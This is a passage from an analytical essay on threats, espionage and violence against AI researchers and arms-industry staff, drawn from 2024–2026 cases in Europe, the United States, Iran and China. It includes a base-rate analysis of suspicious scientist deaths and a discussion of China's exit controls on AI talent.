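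The statement was mainly about the deaths of Iranian leaders, so it was not a direct reply to the killing of scientists. It also differs from the five-step argument about AI, because the Guards accused the companies of helping to kill Iranians with existing technology and did not say they feared losing a race to build advanced AI. An AI researcher could therefore become a target because of how an army uses their company's products, even if they had no part in the military work and were easy to replace.

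The threats continued after the heaviest fighting ended in April. On 27 November the Iranian news agency Mehr published an AI-generated video showing the offices of Amazon, Microsoft and SpaceX exploding, according to iefimerida.gr's *«Μετάνοια ή καταστροφή»* (2026). Three days later Mohsen Rezaei, the head of Iran's Supreme National Security Council, said that Iran could attack American-linked data centres in the Middle East if the United States ordered new strikes, according to Cook's *Iran threatens US-owned data centers* (2026). Rezaei was threatening economic damage, and he had an obvious reason to prefer data centres to researchers, because the buildings are within reach of Iranian missiles while most of the companies' researchers live far away.

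## Arms executives and engineers in the Russia–Ukraine war

By the time Iran threatened American technology companies in 2026, European governments had spent about two years guarding arms executives against suspected Russian assassination plots. Russia has nuclear weapons, as do three members of NATO, the alliance to which Germany belongs. Ukraine has none, but its military intelligence service has reportedly killed at least one weapons engineer just outside Moscow. If these accounts are right, private executives can be targets, and nuclear weapons protect a country's experts less than one might expect.

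### The plot against Armin Papperger

Armin Papperger runs Rheinmetall, Germany's largest arms manufacturer, which makes artillery shells and military vehicles for Ukraine. Early in 2024, American intelligence discovered that the Russian government planned to assassinate him, according to five American and Western officials who spoke to CNN. *US and Germany foiled Russian plot to assassinate CEO of arms manufacturer* (Lillis, Bertrand and Pleitgen, 11 July 2024) reported that this was the most advanced of several Russian plans to kill European arms executives. The United States told Germany about the plot, following its practice of warning people whose lives are in danger, and German security services protected Papperger and foiled it.

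It is unclear how far the plan had got, or whether Russia meant to use its own agents or hire someone locally. Lillis and colleagues list arrests in several other cases of suspected Russian sabotage, but none over the plot against Papperger.

The American warning itself is fairly well established. A senior German official confirmed it to CNN, and Reuters' *Germany says it will not be cowed by Russia* (2024) cited its own source. DW's *US, Germany foil Russia plan to kill German arms boss* (2024) says the *New York Times* and the *Financial Times* also had their own sources. But officials from the same few governments probably briefed all these journalists, so the reports are not fully independent. The Kremlin called the reports fake and objected that they relied on anonymous sources.

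In January 2025 James Appathurai, a NATO deputy assistant secretary-general, discussed the plot under his own name before a committee of the European Parliament. The Gaze's *NATO officially confirms Russian plot to assassinate Rheinmetall CEO* reports that he said there had been "plots to assassinate industry leaders", including the head of Rheinmetall. NV's *Russia’s plot to kill Rheinmetall CEO exposed by NATO* (2025) quotes him as saying "threats to assassinate", a weaker claim. Either way, he made clear that NATO believed the story, but his published remarks add no evidence that an outsider could check.

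Papperger already had state bodyguards when the plot became public. In May 2024, after someone set fire to his garden house, he thanked the German state for keeping him safe. By July his protection was similar to the chancellor's, according to a *Financial Times* report that Reuters cited. The tabloid *Bild* blamed the fire on far-left activists. If Russia had then hired a local criminal to kill him, the police might well have suspected the activists first.

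Unlike the German rocket engineers in Egypt, Papperger was doing work that his government wanted to continue, which helps explain why it guarded him so closely.

### The drone makers

In a similar case, German federal prosecutors announced charges on 1 December 2026 against two people accused of spying for Russia on a Bavarian businessman who supplies drones to Ukraine. Süddeutsche Zeitung's *Zwei mutmaßliche Russland-Spione angeklagt* identifies him as Stefan Thumann, the founder and head of the arms company Donaustahl. Prosecutors say the pair watched him between December 2025 and March 2026 to prepare for what Kyiv Independent's *Two charged for assisting Russian assassination plot against German drone manufacturer* (2026) translates as an "intelligence-led assassination operation".

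The two defendants are charged only with working as agents of a foreign intelligence service, which is easier to prove than a plan to kill. The judge who approved the arrest warrant cited suspected espionage and left out the alleged murder plot, according to The Insider's *Russian intelligence services were preparing an assassination attempt against CEO*, which summarises an investigation by the German newspaper *Die Zeit*. In March, prosecutors said only that the surveillance was "presumably intended" to prepare further intelligence activity, DW reported. They have since become more definite, but in December the Munich court still had to decide whether to hold a trial. Investigators believe that other people would have carried out the killing, so the defendants may not have known about it.

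Germany again relied on a warning from a foreign intelligence service, and even then it nearly lost one of the suspects. Bavarian police detained the man and seized his phones, but had to release him before they could decrypt the phones. He moved to Spain, and the woman allegedly took over. Spanish police arrested him in March.

In August Thumann told the magazine *Stern* that he was fighting Russian military intelligence in a "duel" for his life and had made his will, according to dpa's *Zwei mutmaßliche Russland-Spione angeklagt*. He has told his followers that he cannot attend trade shows, which must be a serious handicap for the head of a small company. But Donaustahl still supplies Ukraine, and Thumann says he knew that Russian intelligence would take an interest in him.

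*Die Zeit* also reported that investigators could not rule out a threat to the director of a second defence company. In June, Serbian border guards had stopped a truck carrying hidden explosives to Bavaria, and the drivers' phones contained contacts with Russian intelligence officers. Donaustahl and other defence companies operate in Bavaria, but the truck's destination is weak evidence of a link to them.

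By October 2026, officials from five European intelligence services had told the *Financial Times* that Russia was stepping up efforts to kill arms executives. Meduza's *Russia is plotting to assassinate defense industry executives in Europe* (2026) summarises their claims, which extend to the heads of small companies that make drones or drone parts. Sinan Selen, the head of Germany's domestic intelligence agency, made part of this case on the record when he told German lawmakers that Russia was deliberately planning violence against individuals, according to Adevărul's *Rusia ar pregăti asasinate în Europa pentru a slăbi sprijinul acordat Ucrainei*.

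Officials who expect assassins will also suspect innocent people. In August 2026 Swedish authorities arrested two young Russian tourists who had camped near an estate owned by the chief executive of Saab, the arms company, and soon released them. The Brussels Times' *European security agencies warned about Russian sabotage plans* cites the arrests as an example of how police may have to treat almost anyone as a potential threat.

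### Frightening an industry

Killing Papperger would have done little to stop Rheinmetall from making shells, because it is a large company with factories, orders and other managers who could take over. Thumann might be harder to replace, because he founded his company and is its public face, but Ukraine buys drones from many other suppliers.

If the intelligence is right, Russia is mainly trying to frighten people. One official told the *Financial Times* that Russia's main goal "is still psychological", and that it wants individuals to think twice before doing business with Ukraine. The Mossad hoped for something similar when it sent threatening letters to the German engineers in Cairo. A government with this aim can threaten anyone whose death would scare the others, not just the few people a project can't do without. So the argument that AI researchers could become targets doesn't depend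 entirely on their being hard to replace.

A failed plot can also serve this purpose if people hear about it. This may be why Russia can tolerate operations that one of the newspaper's sources called "still amateurish" and easy to stop. Governments have to warn the people at risk, but each public warning also spreads fear. Companies then have to pay for guards, which business leaders told the *Financial Times* was a heavy burden, especially for start-ups.

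It is hard to tell how well the intimidation works. Thumann has kept supplying Ukraine, but a company that turned down a Ukrainian order out of fear would probably not announce it.

Russian officials have also taken an interest in ordinary employees. In July 2023, Kremlin strategists studied the Facebook profiles of more than 1,200 people they believed worked at two major German industrial plants, according to documents that a European intelligence service obtained and the *Washington Post* described. They were looking for workers they could manipulate into stirring up unrest. The Kremlin dismissed the newspaper's allegations of Russian sabotage as "Russophobic hysteria".

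### The death of Mikhail Shatsky

On 10 December 2024 someone shot a man dead near Kotelniki, just outside Moscow. Two days later, Ukrainian media identified him as Mikhail Shatsky, the head of software at the Mars design bureau, which makes guidance systems for Russian missiles and spacecraft. He had reportedly overseen the upgrade of the Kh-59 cruise missile to the Kh-69.

RFE/RL, an American-funded broadcaster, noted that police had not commented and that nobody had independently verified the reports naming Shatsky. Journalists at the Russian investigative outlet Important Stories then found that a video of the body was filmed ten minutes' walk from Shatsky's home, according to The New Times' *In the Moscow region, the deputy chief designer of the design bureau* (2024). This makes the identification fairly convincing. Russian investigators classified the shooting as a contract killing.

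The case that Ukraine killed Shatsky rests on unnamed officials. Romanenko (2024), in *Russian Defence Ministry software designer involved in developing new drones was killed*, attributes the killing to Ukrainian military intelligence, citing sources in Ukraine's security services and Russian social media. A source in Ukraine's armed forces told Fornusek (2024), in *Ukraine's intelligence kills Russian engineer who was modernizing missiles, source claims*, only that military intelligence was likely behind it. *Cruise missile designer Shatsky liquidated in Moscow*, from Ukraine's state news agency Ukrinform, says that military intelligence "may be linked" to the death. Ukraine probably was responsible, since it had a strong motive and its own officials spread the story. But an intelligence service at war may also want credit for a killing it did not carry out, because the claim could frighten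 other engineers.

There is even less evidence that Shatsky worked on AI for drones. Euromaidan Press' *Russia’s Kh-69 cruise missile developer shot dead near Moscow* says he worked on "implementing AI", but attributes this only to media reports. The description may come from his research on spacecraft. Espreso's *Senior Russian official involved in missile modernization killed in Moscow* (2024) reports that he had used the theory of neural networks, the kind of program behind most modern AI, to forecast the reliability of onboard control systems. Daryo's *Russian missile scientist is gunned down in Moscow* (2024) reports that he also worked on new drones and taught in a university department for unmanned systems. Someone could easily have combined these facts into a claim that he was building AI for drones. He may have been, but the reports mostly describe a missile engineer and give no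 sign that he was killed for his knowledge of AI.

Like Walter Thiel at Peenemünde, Shatsky was killed too late to stop the missile he had worked on, the Kh-69. Russia had fired one at a power station in the Kyiv region in April 2024, eight months before the shooting. His death may have slowed later improvements or the new drones, but no one has published an estimate of any delay.

### Nuclear weapons as a shield

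If Ukraine killed Shatsky, a country without nuclear weapons killed an engineer on the edge of a nuclear power's capital. Russia's nuclear arsenal probably failed to deter the attack because a threat to use it over one engineer would not have been believable. Ukraine also had little more to fear from conventional retaliation, since Russia was already attacking its cities and power stations.

Germany relies on its allies' nuclear weapons. Under Article 5 of the NATO treaty, an armed attack on one member counts as an attack on all. If the intelligence about Papperger was correct, Russia did not expect the murder of one businessman to start a war with the alliance. A senior NATO official said in July 2024 that he was not confident that assassination plots fell below the threshold of armed conflict. But officials described only modest measures: sharing intelligence, exposing plots and guarding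 people at risk.

A German court had already held the Russian state responsible for the 2019 murder of a Chechen-Georgian exile in a Berlin park, and had given the gunman a life sentence. If the later accusations are true, the case evidently did not deter Russia from considering further killings in Germany.

Nuclear weapons might protect people inside the countries that own them more than people elsewhere. In 2024 an arms executive told Reuters that American intelligence agencies saw no threat to company heads based in the United States. Russia may have been more careful there because of the American nuclear arsenal, or it may have found Europe easier to reach.

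Having nuclear weapons does not protect a country from every kind of covert attack. Britain and France both have them, yet in 2024 British prosecutors charged several men with working with Russian intelligence to burn down a warehouse in London, and France detained a man accused of making bombs for a Russian sabotage campaign. The Bulgarian newspaper 24 Chasa reported that the US Justice Department disclosed a Russian network in September 2026. According to American investigators, the network had planned to kill Russian opposition figures and carry out sabotage in Europe and the United States. These are accusations, and the alleged assassination targets were Russian exiles, whose killing Russia may consider an internal matter.

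Nuclear weapons may deter large, open attacks better than secret killings. The two big air attacks on scientists, at Peenemünde and in Iran, both hit countries without nuclear weapons. A nuclear power could treat a similar bombardment as the start of a major war, but it would struggle to justify that response to a single shooting that nobody had admitted to. Two cases are too few to establish this, but the nuclear weapons of the United States and China may make an open campaign like Israel's against their AI researchers very unlikely without preventing a secret killing.

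### The importance of the war

Russia does not seem to have been desperate in Tobey's sense. In 2024 the senior NATO official thought it was taking advantage of Western elections and the time before more weapons reached Ukraine. Two years later, European intelligence officials said Russia wanted to weaken support for Ukraine while the front was stalled and the Russian economy was struggling. If these assessments are right, a state may plan to kill foreign civilians for an ordinary wartime advantage, well before it believes its survival is at stake.

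The officials also told the *Financial Times* that even Russian intelligence services had once considered assassinating European civilians taboo. If so, a long war can erode the kind of restraint that the superpowers showed in the Cold War.

But all these cases grew out of an existing war. Papperger and Thumann were supplying weapons for use against Russian troops, and Shatsky was improving missiles that Russia was firing at Ukraine. None was targeted out of fear of what he might invent in a few years. Russia and Ukraine also did not have to fear that a killing would start a war between them, as the United States and China would.

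The comparison would be much closer if the United States and China were already at war and using AI to fight. The staff of a lab that supplied one army could then be in much the same position as Papperger or Shatsky. Researchers at labs without military contracts might be safer, but only if the enemy knew which labs had contracts and chose its targets accordingly.

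## Spying, violence and unexplained deaths in the United States

If American prosecutors are right, Russia's campaign against companies that help Ukraine reached California in 2026. That year, OpenAI staff also found a hidden recorder in a meeting room, a man allegedly attacked the home of the company's chief executive, Sam Altman, and the federal government looked into the cases of about eleven scientists who had died or gone missing. The evidence that a foreign state was involved is much better for some of these events than for others, though anyone who already expects great powers to attack AI researchers could read them as the first signs of such attacks.

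### The man who followed Palantir employees

On 3 September 2026 a man in a rented car followed a woman for nearly 30 miles as she drove from work in Palo Alto towards San Francisco. Prosecutors say he ran a red light to keep up with her and gave up only after she had called the police and headed for a police station, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russian spy stalked, photographed Silicon Valley tech defense company workers, feds say* (2026). Igor D'iu, a 25-year-old Russian, told police the next day that he was the driver. He said he had wanted to ask her on a date.

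D'iu later gave the FBI a different account, which an agent set out in a sworn statement and Defence24's *Palantir targeted by Russian intelligence* describes in detail. D'iu said that people on the messaging app Telegram had recruited him to gather information in the United States, sent him a plane ticket to Mexico City and put him in touch with someone who helped him cross the border. Prosecutors allege that the recruiters then told him to photograph employees' laptop screens in a café near the company's office and asked him to check whether certain people lived at four addresses. The FBI linked all four addresses to employees.

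In October agents searched D'iu's belongings and found ten addresses in a notebook, at least five of them employees' homes. They also found profiles of at least three employees that covered their families, education and careers and assessed their strengths and weaknesses. D'iu said his contacts had sent him the profiles. Prosecutors also accuse him of searching for a senior executive's home address, according to CBS News' *U.S. indicts alleged Russian agent for spying on Silicon Valley defense firm*.

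On 17 November a grand jury indicted D'iu on four counts: conspiring to act as an agent of a foreign government, acting as one, stalking, and identity document fraud. He faces up to 21 years in prison, according to The Kyiv Independent's *'Unacceptable attempt at intimidation'*. He pleaded not guilty a week later, according to *Россиянин Дью не признал вину в суде в США* (2026) from the Russian state news agency RIA Novosti. The court kept him in custody and set the next hearing for 17 December. Prosecutors have not charged him with espionage, according to *Россиянин Игорь Дью отверг все обвинения в суде в США* from the Moscow outlet m24.ru.

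The evidence that Russia directed D'iu is fairly good, though most of it is indirect. He said that when he asked his contacts whom he was working for, they answered "the motherland". They also told him that the company supplied Ukraine with weapons, but anyone on Telegram could have made either claim. The FBI agent adds that the contacts recruited and instructed D'iu much as Russian intelligence services do, and that the choice of targets suited those services. Prosecutors have not publicly named a Russian agency. A criminal gang could also have wanted the company's data, and might have used the war to motivate a Russian recruit. If the case goes to trial, prosecutors will have to prove that D'iu agreed to act under the direction or control of a foreign government.

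The court documents do not name the company, but a source told Reuters that it was Palantir, according to The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice charges Russian for targeting Palantir as foreign agent*. Ukraine's armed forces use Palantir's software to choose targets, and in January 2026 the Ukrainian defence ministry listed the company among its partners in a project to train and test military AI models.

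Prosecutors say the operation targeted Palantir's staff because the company helps Ukraine. That makes the case similar to the alleged plots against Armin Papperger and Stefan Thumann in Germany. It has less to do with the argument about an AI race, since nobody claims that Russia feared what Palantir might invent. It is unclear whether the employees were chosen for their expertise. D'iu allegedly followed two of them on consecutive days as they left the office, which looks more like following staff in general than pursuing a key engineer. But the profiles suggest that his contacts were interested in particular people.

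A person familiar with Palantir's thinking told Reuters that the attempted breach had failed and would not change the company's support for Ukraine. If the charges are true, a state arranged for people who work on military software to be followed home from their office in California. This is much closer to what Rehman and Frazier fear than the theft of files is.

### The recorder at OpenAI

On 30 September 2026, OpenAI employees found an audio recorder in a conference room that executives used. The company traced it to Abdulrahman Alfozan, a Saudi engineer who had worked there since July 2025, and called in the FBI, which arrested him on 9 October. The US Department of Justice's *Saudi National Arrested for Installing Surreptitious Audio Recording Device at OpenAI* (2026) announced one charge of using, or trying to use, a device to intercept oral communications. Alfozan has pleaded not guilty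 and faces up to five years in prison.

Senior officials described the case in much broader terms. Kash Patel, the FBI director, said the recorder was meant to capture discussions of OpenAI's superintelligence technology. Jay Clayton, the intelligence chief, said the case had national security implications. Prosecutors argued against bail, citing Alfozan's frequent contact with an unnamed member of the Saudi royal family, according to Al-Monitor's *US judge orders Saudi engineer held in OpenAI case* (2026). They also said a member of the Saudi military had paid for a flight for Alfozan's wife and son, according to The National's *Saudi man suspected of spying on OpenAI released on bond* (2026). On 19 October Judge Alex Tse ruled that Alfozan might flee and kept him in custody.

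In November, prosecutors told the court that they knew of no evidence that Alfozan had committed espionage, stolen trade secrets or acted for a foreign government. Tse then released him on a $1 million bond and said, "There is no spy story that we are talking about right now," according to Hindustan Times' *‘No spy story’*. But at the same hearing, a prosecutor said that investigators had recovered 540 recordings from one of Alfozan's devices, including dozens that allegedly captured OpenAI meetings, and had found trade-secret material on his computer.

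These statements are compatible. An engineer could have had trade secrets on his computer without stealing them, and someone could have recorded meetings for himself or a competitor. OpenAI said in October that it had no indication he had improperly accessed source code, customer data or model weights (the numbers that make up a trained AI model), according to CBS News' *FBI arrests OpenAI employee for allegedly planting recording device in company offices*.

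In early December prosecutors asked the court to return Alfozan to custody because of his extensive ties to Saudi Arabia. KQED's *Federal Prosecutors Want to Revoke Release of Alleged OpenAI Spy* (2026) calls him an alleged spy in its headline, but prosecutors had still not accused him in court of being a foreign agent. His trial was due to begin on 20 January, though the defence planned to seek a delay.

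Alfozan's Saudi ties are better evidence that he could leave the United States than that he was spying for Saudi Arabia. A Saudi agent would probably have such contacts, but so might any well-connected Saudi living abroad, and the royal family has thousands of members. In 2022 a jury found Ahmad Abouammo, a former Twitter employee, guilty of spying for the kingdom. That precedent makes a Saudi role easier to believe, but it is not evidence about Alfozan himself. Even if Saudi Arabia were responsible, the case would show a rich middle power trying to learn what OpenAI was doing rather than a great power trying to stop it.

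### Warnings to lab staff

OpenAI had been warning its employees about spies before it found the recorder. In one of its training scenarios, a spy brings a child to a San Francisco playground and befriends an employee there, according to a Wall Street Journal article republished by Mint, an Indian newspaper. It is unclear whether this ever happened. Company leaders have also warned of people who might offer money, listen in cafés or try to seduce staff. Employees at Anthropic and Google have received similar warnings.

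In a filing with the US financial regulator before it listed its shares in November 2026, Anthropic said that people using false identities had already tried to get jobs there and that it expected more of them. Anthropic also warned that state-backed actors and competitors could put pressure on staff after they joined, according to *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026). Companies selling shares have a legal reason to list everything that might go wrong, so this warning is weak evidence that anyone has been pressuring Anthropic's staff. The company does say that applicants have used false identities, but they may have done so for ordinary reasons, such as a salary they could not otherwise get.

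In the best-established case, a court convicted a former Google software engineer in January 2026 of stealing thousands of pages of AI trade secrets and giving them to China. DiMolfetta reported that the former officials who testified to the House Intelligence Committee that July were also talking about stolen technology.

Security consultants suspect that there are many more spies. Randy Watt, one such consultant, said after Alfozan's arrest that catching one person "means there are half a dozen out there". He gave no evidence for the ratio, and his firm sells threat assessments. Because spies try to avoid discovery, court cases must undercount them, but nobody outside the intelligence agencies can say by how much.

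The search for spies can also harm innocent employees. The big AI companies employ many foreign nationals, and much of the world's top AI talent comes from China. Several Trump administration officials have called the companies' Chinese employees a national security vulnerability. Anthropic has recruited people from American intelligence for "internal risk" jobs that involve watching its own staff, according to a *Financial Times* report that Constantin summarises. The company has good reason to do this, but a researcher who comes under suspicion because of their nationality could end up in a position like Qian Xuesen's and might take their skills elsewhere.

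### How spying can lead to physical danger

A home address, the names of relatives and the route someone takes from work are as useful to a blackmailer or a killer as to a recruiter planning a friendly approach. The material that agents say they found on D'iu would have been useful to any of them, and the woman he followed could not have known which she was dealing with. Even the pair accused of watching Thumann in Germany may not have known what their surveillance was for.

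The FBI agent in D'iu's case compared him with Héctor Alejandro Cabrera Fuentes, a Mexican whom a court in Florida sentenced in 2022. Fuentes had agreed to find out where a person who had given the United States information about the Russian government parked their car. He accepted the task from a man he believed to be a Russian official. Knowing where the car was parked would have helped someone follow or harm the informant, but not steal documents.

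Surveillance sometimes leads to harassment. In June 2025 prosecutors charged two men with stalking a Los Angeles artist who had criticised Xi Jinping, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Two foreign nationals charged with stalking a Los Angeles artist* (2025). The men allegedly had the artist watched, had a tracking device put on the artist's car and slashed its tyres. They also allegedly paid $36,500 to have two people persuade the artist not to display statues of Xi and his wife, but those two people were working with the FBI. Prosecutors accused the same men of trying to send American missiles, drones and other military equipment to China. These were only charges, and the motive was political criticism, but the same men allegedly both sought technology and intimidated an individual.

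Blackmail is closer to violence because it already depends on a threat. Watt thinks spies may be looking for personal secrets to use against employees, as well as technical information. A blackmailer may first threaten to expose an affair or a debt, and can threaten the victim's family if that fails. Victims have an obvious reason to hide the blackmail from their employer and the police, who may then find out too late to protect them.

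Spies can also help an assassin choose a target, a step Tobey considered one of the difficulties of such attacks. Someone with access to a lab's private meetings would know far better whom the lab depended on than someone who read its published papers. Stolen data can endanger outsiders too. Prosecutors said Abouammo gave Saudi Arabia private information about Twitter users linked with critics of the kingdom, in exchange for hundreds of thousands of dollars.

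Some of the danger is accidental, because intelligence services that hire people over the internet cannot control them closely. D'iu allegedly chased a frightened driver along back roads and through a red light, which could have killed someone even if his contacts only wanted information. After the police telephoned him, his contacts told him to leave California for a while, but he came back within three weeks.

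Most spying probably never leads to violence, because an intelligence service with a source inside a lab has good reason to leave the staff alone. The risk grows when the service stops learning anything useful, or when its government decides that frightening people matters more than learning from them.

### Attacks and threats by individuals

The most serious known attack on anyone at an American AI lab had no apparent connection with a foreign state. On 10 April 2026 a man from Texas allegedly threw a firebomb at Altman's house. Police found a manifesto that called for killing AI company heads and investors. Prosecutors charged him with attempted murder and attempted arson, and by July he had pleaded not guilty, according to The Wall Street Journal.

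Five days after the attack, a man slipped into the lobby of Anthropic's office in San Francisco with an envelope bearing a senior executive's name. He told a guard that the executive was "going to be killed" and that he needed to warn someone. Nobody was hurt, and police made no arrest. It is hard to tell from this whether he was threatening the executive or sincerely trying to warn someone.

The Journal's reporters also saw police records of threats against ordinary employees. In April, a man who had applied for a job at Anthropic under a false name allegedly threatened to skin the children of its staff, whom he accused of stealing his work. Police classed this as a terroristic threat but did not arrest him, and he said he did not really want to hurt anyone. In June, a man in Oklahoma who wanted a refund and had been unable to reach a person wrote that he would come to the office with his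 pistol.

Neither man seems to have cared what the people he threatened did at the company. The manifesto included investors, who can be very important to a lab without knowing how to build AI. Even Corgi, an AI insurance company with about 200 employees, has had people shouting outside its San Francisco café and its free shuttle bus vandalised. Being easy to replace might protect a researcher from a calculating government, but not from someone who hates the whole industry.

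These cases also suggest that a false identity is weaker evidence of state involvement than it appears. In its filing, Anthropic treats applicants with false identities as a security threat, and some of them may well work for foreign governments. But the man who threatened the children had also used a false name, and his complaint was personal. An investigator who knew only about the application could easily have suspected him of being a foreign agent.

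A foreign state could take advantage of this confusion, for example by finding someone already angry about AI and offering them money over Telegram. There is no sign this happened in the Texas man's case. But the more threats from private individuals the police have to handle, the longer they may take to notice one that came from a foreign state.

Threats have led some industry leaders to avoid talking about AI in public, and several who used to warn that it would destroy jobs now emphasise its benefits. The Journal links these changes to fear of a backlash, although companies also have commercial reasons to sound more cheerful. They have not slowed their work on new models in response. A government that tried to stop a lab by intimidation might also quieten its executives without delaying its research.

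### Threat counts and security budgets

Liferaft, which monitors online threats for large corporations, says that digital threats against AI company heads and data centres rose sevenfold between late February and May 2026, then fell somewhat in June. Liferaft benefits when customers are worried. Its figure combines threats against people with threats against buildings, and a sevenfold rise means much less if the starting number was small. The attack on Altman's home came in the middle of the period and may have inspired many people to post threats they had no intention of carrying out.

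Companies' spending on executive protection is evidence of how seriously they take the danger. Equilar, a firm that analyses company filings, found that 38.1 per cent of technology companies in the S&P 500, an index of large American companies, disclosed such spending in 2025, up from 26.8 per cent in 2021. Palantir's spending rose by 150 per cent in a year to nearly $3 million, and Oracle's rose from $3 million to $5.6 million. Salesforce spent about $4 million, roughly $1 million more than in 2024.

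These figures predate the attack on Altman's home, so they can't reflect the wave of threats that Liferaft counted. They also leave out OpenAI and Anthropic, neither of which had publicly traded shares in 2025. And they don't show what the companies feared. A board may pay for a bodyguard because it fears an angry customer, a kidnapper after money or a foreign agent.

Executive protection does little for researchers, because the spending that companies report covers only a few people at the top. Measures for everyone else are much cheaper. A security professional told the Journal that AI companies increasingly discourage ordinary employees from wearing their logos because of the risk of attack. Yet a government that wanted to damage a lab's research might need to remove someone well below the chief executive. Several proposals would have the state protect such people.

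### Dead and missing scientists

The 2026 federal inquiry covered about eleven American scientists who had died or disappeared. The number sounds alarming, especially after Israel's killings in Iran. Whether it is surprising depends on how many such cases would have occurred anyway, and therefore on the size of the group the scientists came from.

Suppose the group consists of 100,000 people who work in sensitive areas of science and engineering. If 2 in every 1,000 die each year, which is low for American adults of working age, there will be about 200 deaths a year. Most will be from illness and attract no attention. Suppose the deaths that might look suspicious (murders, suicides and accidents) occur at a rate of 20 per 100,000 a year, well below the rate for Americans in general, and that one person in 100,000 goes missing each year and stays missing for a long time. These rates are assumptions,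 but they are fairly cautious.

| Kind of case | Assumed yearly rate | Expected in three years among 100,000 people | Expected in three years among 10,000 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Murder, suicide or accident | 20 per 100,000 | 60 | 6 |
| Long disappearance | 1 per 100,000 | 3 | 0.3 |
| Total | 21 per 100,000 | 63 | 6.3 |

In a group of 100,000, a list of eleven suspicious cases would have to leave out most of those expected by chance. In a group of 10,000, eleven would be more than expected, but chance alone would still produce eleven or more about one time in eighteen.

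Even one in eighteen overstates how surprising the list would be, because that figure applies only if someone chose the group before looking at the deaths. Usually somebody notices two or three strange deaths, looks for others like them, and only then decides what the victims had in common. Statisticians compare this to a man who shoots at the side of a barn and then paints a target around the bullet holes. If there are too few nuclear scientists, whoever is compiling the list can add space engineers, retired staff or administrators at the same laboratories, or go back another year. There are far more than eighteen ways to define a field of science and a period of time, so some of them are bound to contain a cluster that looks unlikely.

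To test fairly whether a group of deaths is connected, investigators would need to define the group, the period and the kinds of death in advance, then count every case, including the unremarkable ones. They would also need to look for connections that chance does not explain, such as a shared project or threats that several victims had received. The attacks in Iran from 2010 to 2012 hardly needed such a test, since at least three of the five victims had attended the same secret meetings.

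If 63 cases are expected, the true number will often be eight higher or lower by chance, so three murders by a state could easily go unnoticed in the total. Even when a base rate shows that a list of deaths is not evidence of a campaign, police and medical examiners still have to establish the cause of each death to rule out murder. Solved cases should come off the list, including murders if the killer had a private motive.

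People will probably compile lists like this about AI researchers. In a group of 5,000 mostly young researchers, of whom one in 1,000 dies each year, there would be about five deaths a year even without foreign involvement, and some would be sudden or hard to explain. Iranian state television has already blamed the Mossad for Ali Ehsanian's death in France. If the United States or China wrongly blamed the other for a researcher's death, it might retaliate for an attack that never happened.

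## China's travel controls on AI researchers

The Chinese government worries that its AI researchers will emigrate or talk too freely abroad. In early 2025 officials only advised them to avoid the United States. By autumn 2026 some people at private companies reportedly needed official permission before any trip abroad, and a new regulation had added grounds for exit bans, which forbid people to leave the country. The regulation is public, but nearly everything known about the permission requirement comes from unnamed sources.

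### From advice to approval

The Wall Street Journal reported on 28 February 2025 that Chinese authorities were telling leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid travelling to the United States. According to the Taipei Times (2025), the Journal's unnamed sources said officials feared that travellers would reveal China's progress in AI, or that the United States would detain executives and use them as bargaining chips. GZERO Media (2025) reported that the warnings came from officials in technology hubs such as Beijing and Shanghai and were not an outright ban. According to The Decoder, officials also worried that American companies would buy or license Chinese technology.

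Ten months later Meta announced it was buying Manus for about $2 billion. Manus makes AI agents, programs that carry out multi-step tasks with little supervision. Its founders started it in China in 2022 and then moved its headquarters and core team to Singapore. In March 2026 China's state planning agency summoned two of the co-founders, Xiao Hong and Ji Yichao, to a meeting in Beijing and questioned them about possible breaches of investment rules. It told them they could not leave the country, although neither had been charged. The Straits Times' *Beijing restricts Singapore-based Manus founders from leaving China* attributes this account to three people who spoke to the *Financial Times*.

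On 27 April the planning agency announced an order to undo Manus's sale to Meta, according to Global Times' *AI agent Manus formally resumes independent operations*. In August the *Financial Times* reported that China planned to let the founders travel again because the company was separating from Meta (summarised in RTP's *Pequim vai levantar proibição de viagem a fundadores de empresa de IA*). On 8 October the Singapore newspaper Lianhe Zaobao reported that Xiao was free to leave, in *Manus经历收购风波后融资5亿美元 创始人肖弘已解除边控* (2026). In December the newspaper's *卷入大国博弈近一年 Manus何以金蝉脱壳* (2026) reported that both travel bans had ended. By then Manus had raised more than $500 million and was still based in Singapore.

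The timing suggests that officials used the exit bans mainly to get the sale reversed. If they had wanted to keep the founders' knowledge in China, they probably would not have let the founders return to Singapore. The bans may also have had the more ordinary purpose of keeping the two founders available as witnesses during an investigation.

In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that government agencies had imposed a much broader control, telling some founders, researchers and executives at private firms, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, that they needed approval before travelling abroad. Previously, some private-sector engineers had to report their trips but did not always need permission. According to the report, carried by The Straits Times as *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*, officials choose people by how important they think each one is to the country, more than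 by rank or employer. Bloomberg's sources could not say how many people were affected or which jobs officials might add. The industry ministry, Alibaba and DeepSeek did not respond to Bloomberg's questions.

The Information, a technology site, separately reported that some DeepSeek staff had been asked to surrender their passports. *China's New Exit Controls On Tech Talent And Capital Rattle Global Firms* (Prior, 2026) repeats this without saying who asked them.

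### The September rules

On 31 July 2026, China published a new regulation on entering and leaving the country, which took effect on 15 September. Article 4, as translated in Sinocism's *Regulation of the State Council on Exit and Entry Administration* (2026), lets government ministries stop a citizen from leaving who has violated export controls or rules on technology trade in a way that "may endanger national industrial security or technological security". It limits exit bans for two other kinds of offence to between six months and three years, but gives no time limit for the technology cases.

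Some reports made the rules sound broader than they are. CNA's *China's new tech, national security exit-entry rules take effect* opens by saying they bar anyone "deemed a potential threat" to technology security, and Prior writes that they specifically target professionals in batteries, rare earths and AI. Article 4, however, names no industry and requires a violation. China's immigration administration complained about such coverage in Global Times' *New exit-entry rules facilitate lawful cross-border travel, won’t restrict normal activities* (2026) and said ordinary travel would not be affected. Song and Guan (2026), writing for the Chinese law firm Han Kun, conclude that officials may not ban someone only because of their job or employer, and that the regulation creates no new travel approval system.

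If they are right, the approvals Bloomberg described in May must have some other legal basis, which Bloomberg does not identify. The approvals began before the regulation existed and apply to people who have not been accused of breaking a rule.

The regulation still leaves officials a lot of discretion. They normally have to tell a banned person the facts, the reasons and how to challenge the decision, but Article 6 lets them say nothing if doing so could affect national security or a criminal investigation, so a researcher might discover the ban only at the airport. Mark Jia, a law professor at Georgetown University, said that because China now defines national security so broadly, people could easily face bans "without even these basic procedural protections" (ETV Bharat, *China Can Block Citizens From Leaving The Country Over National Security*, 2026).

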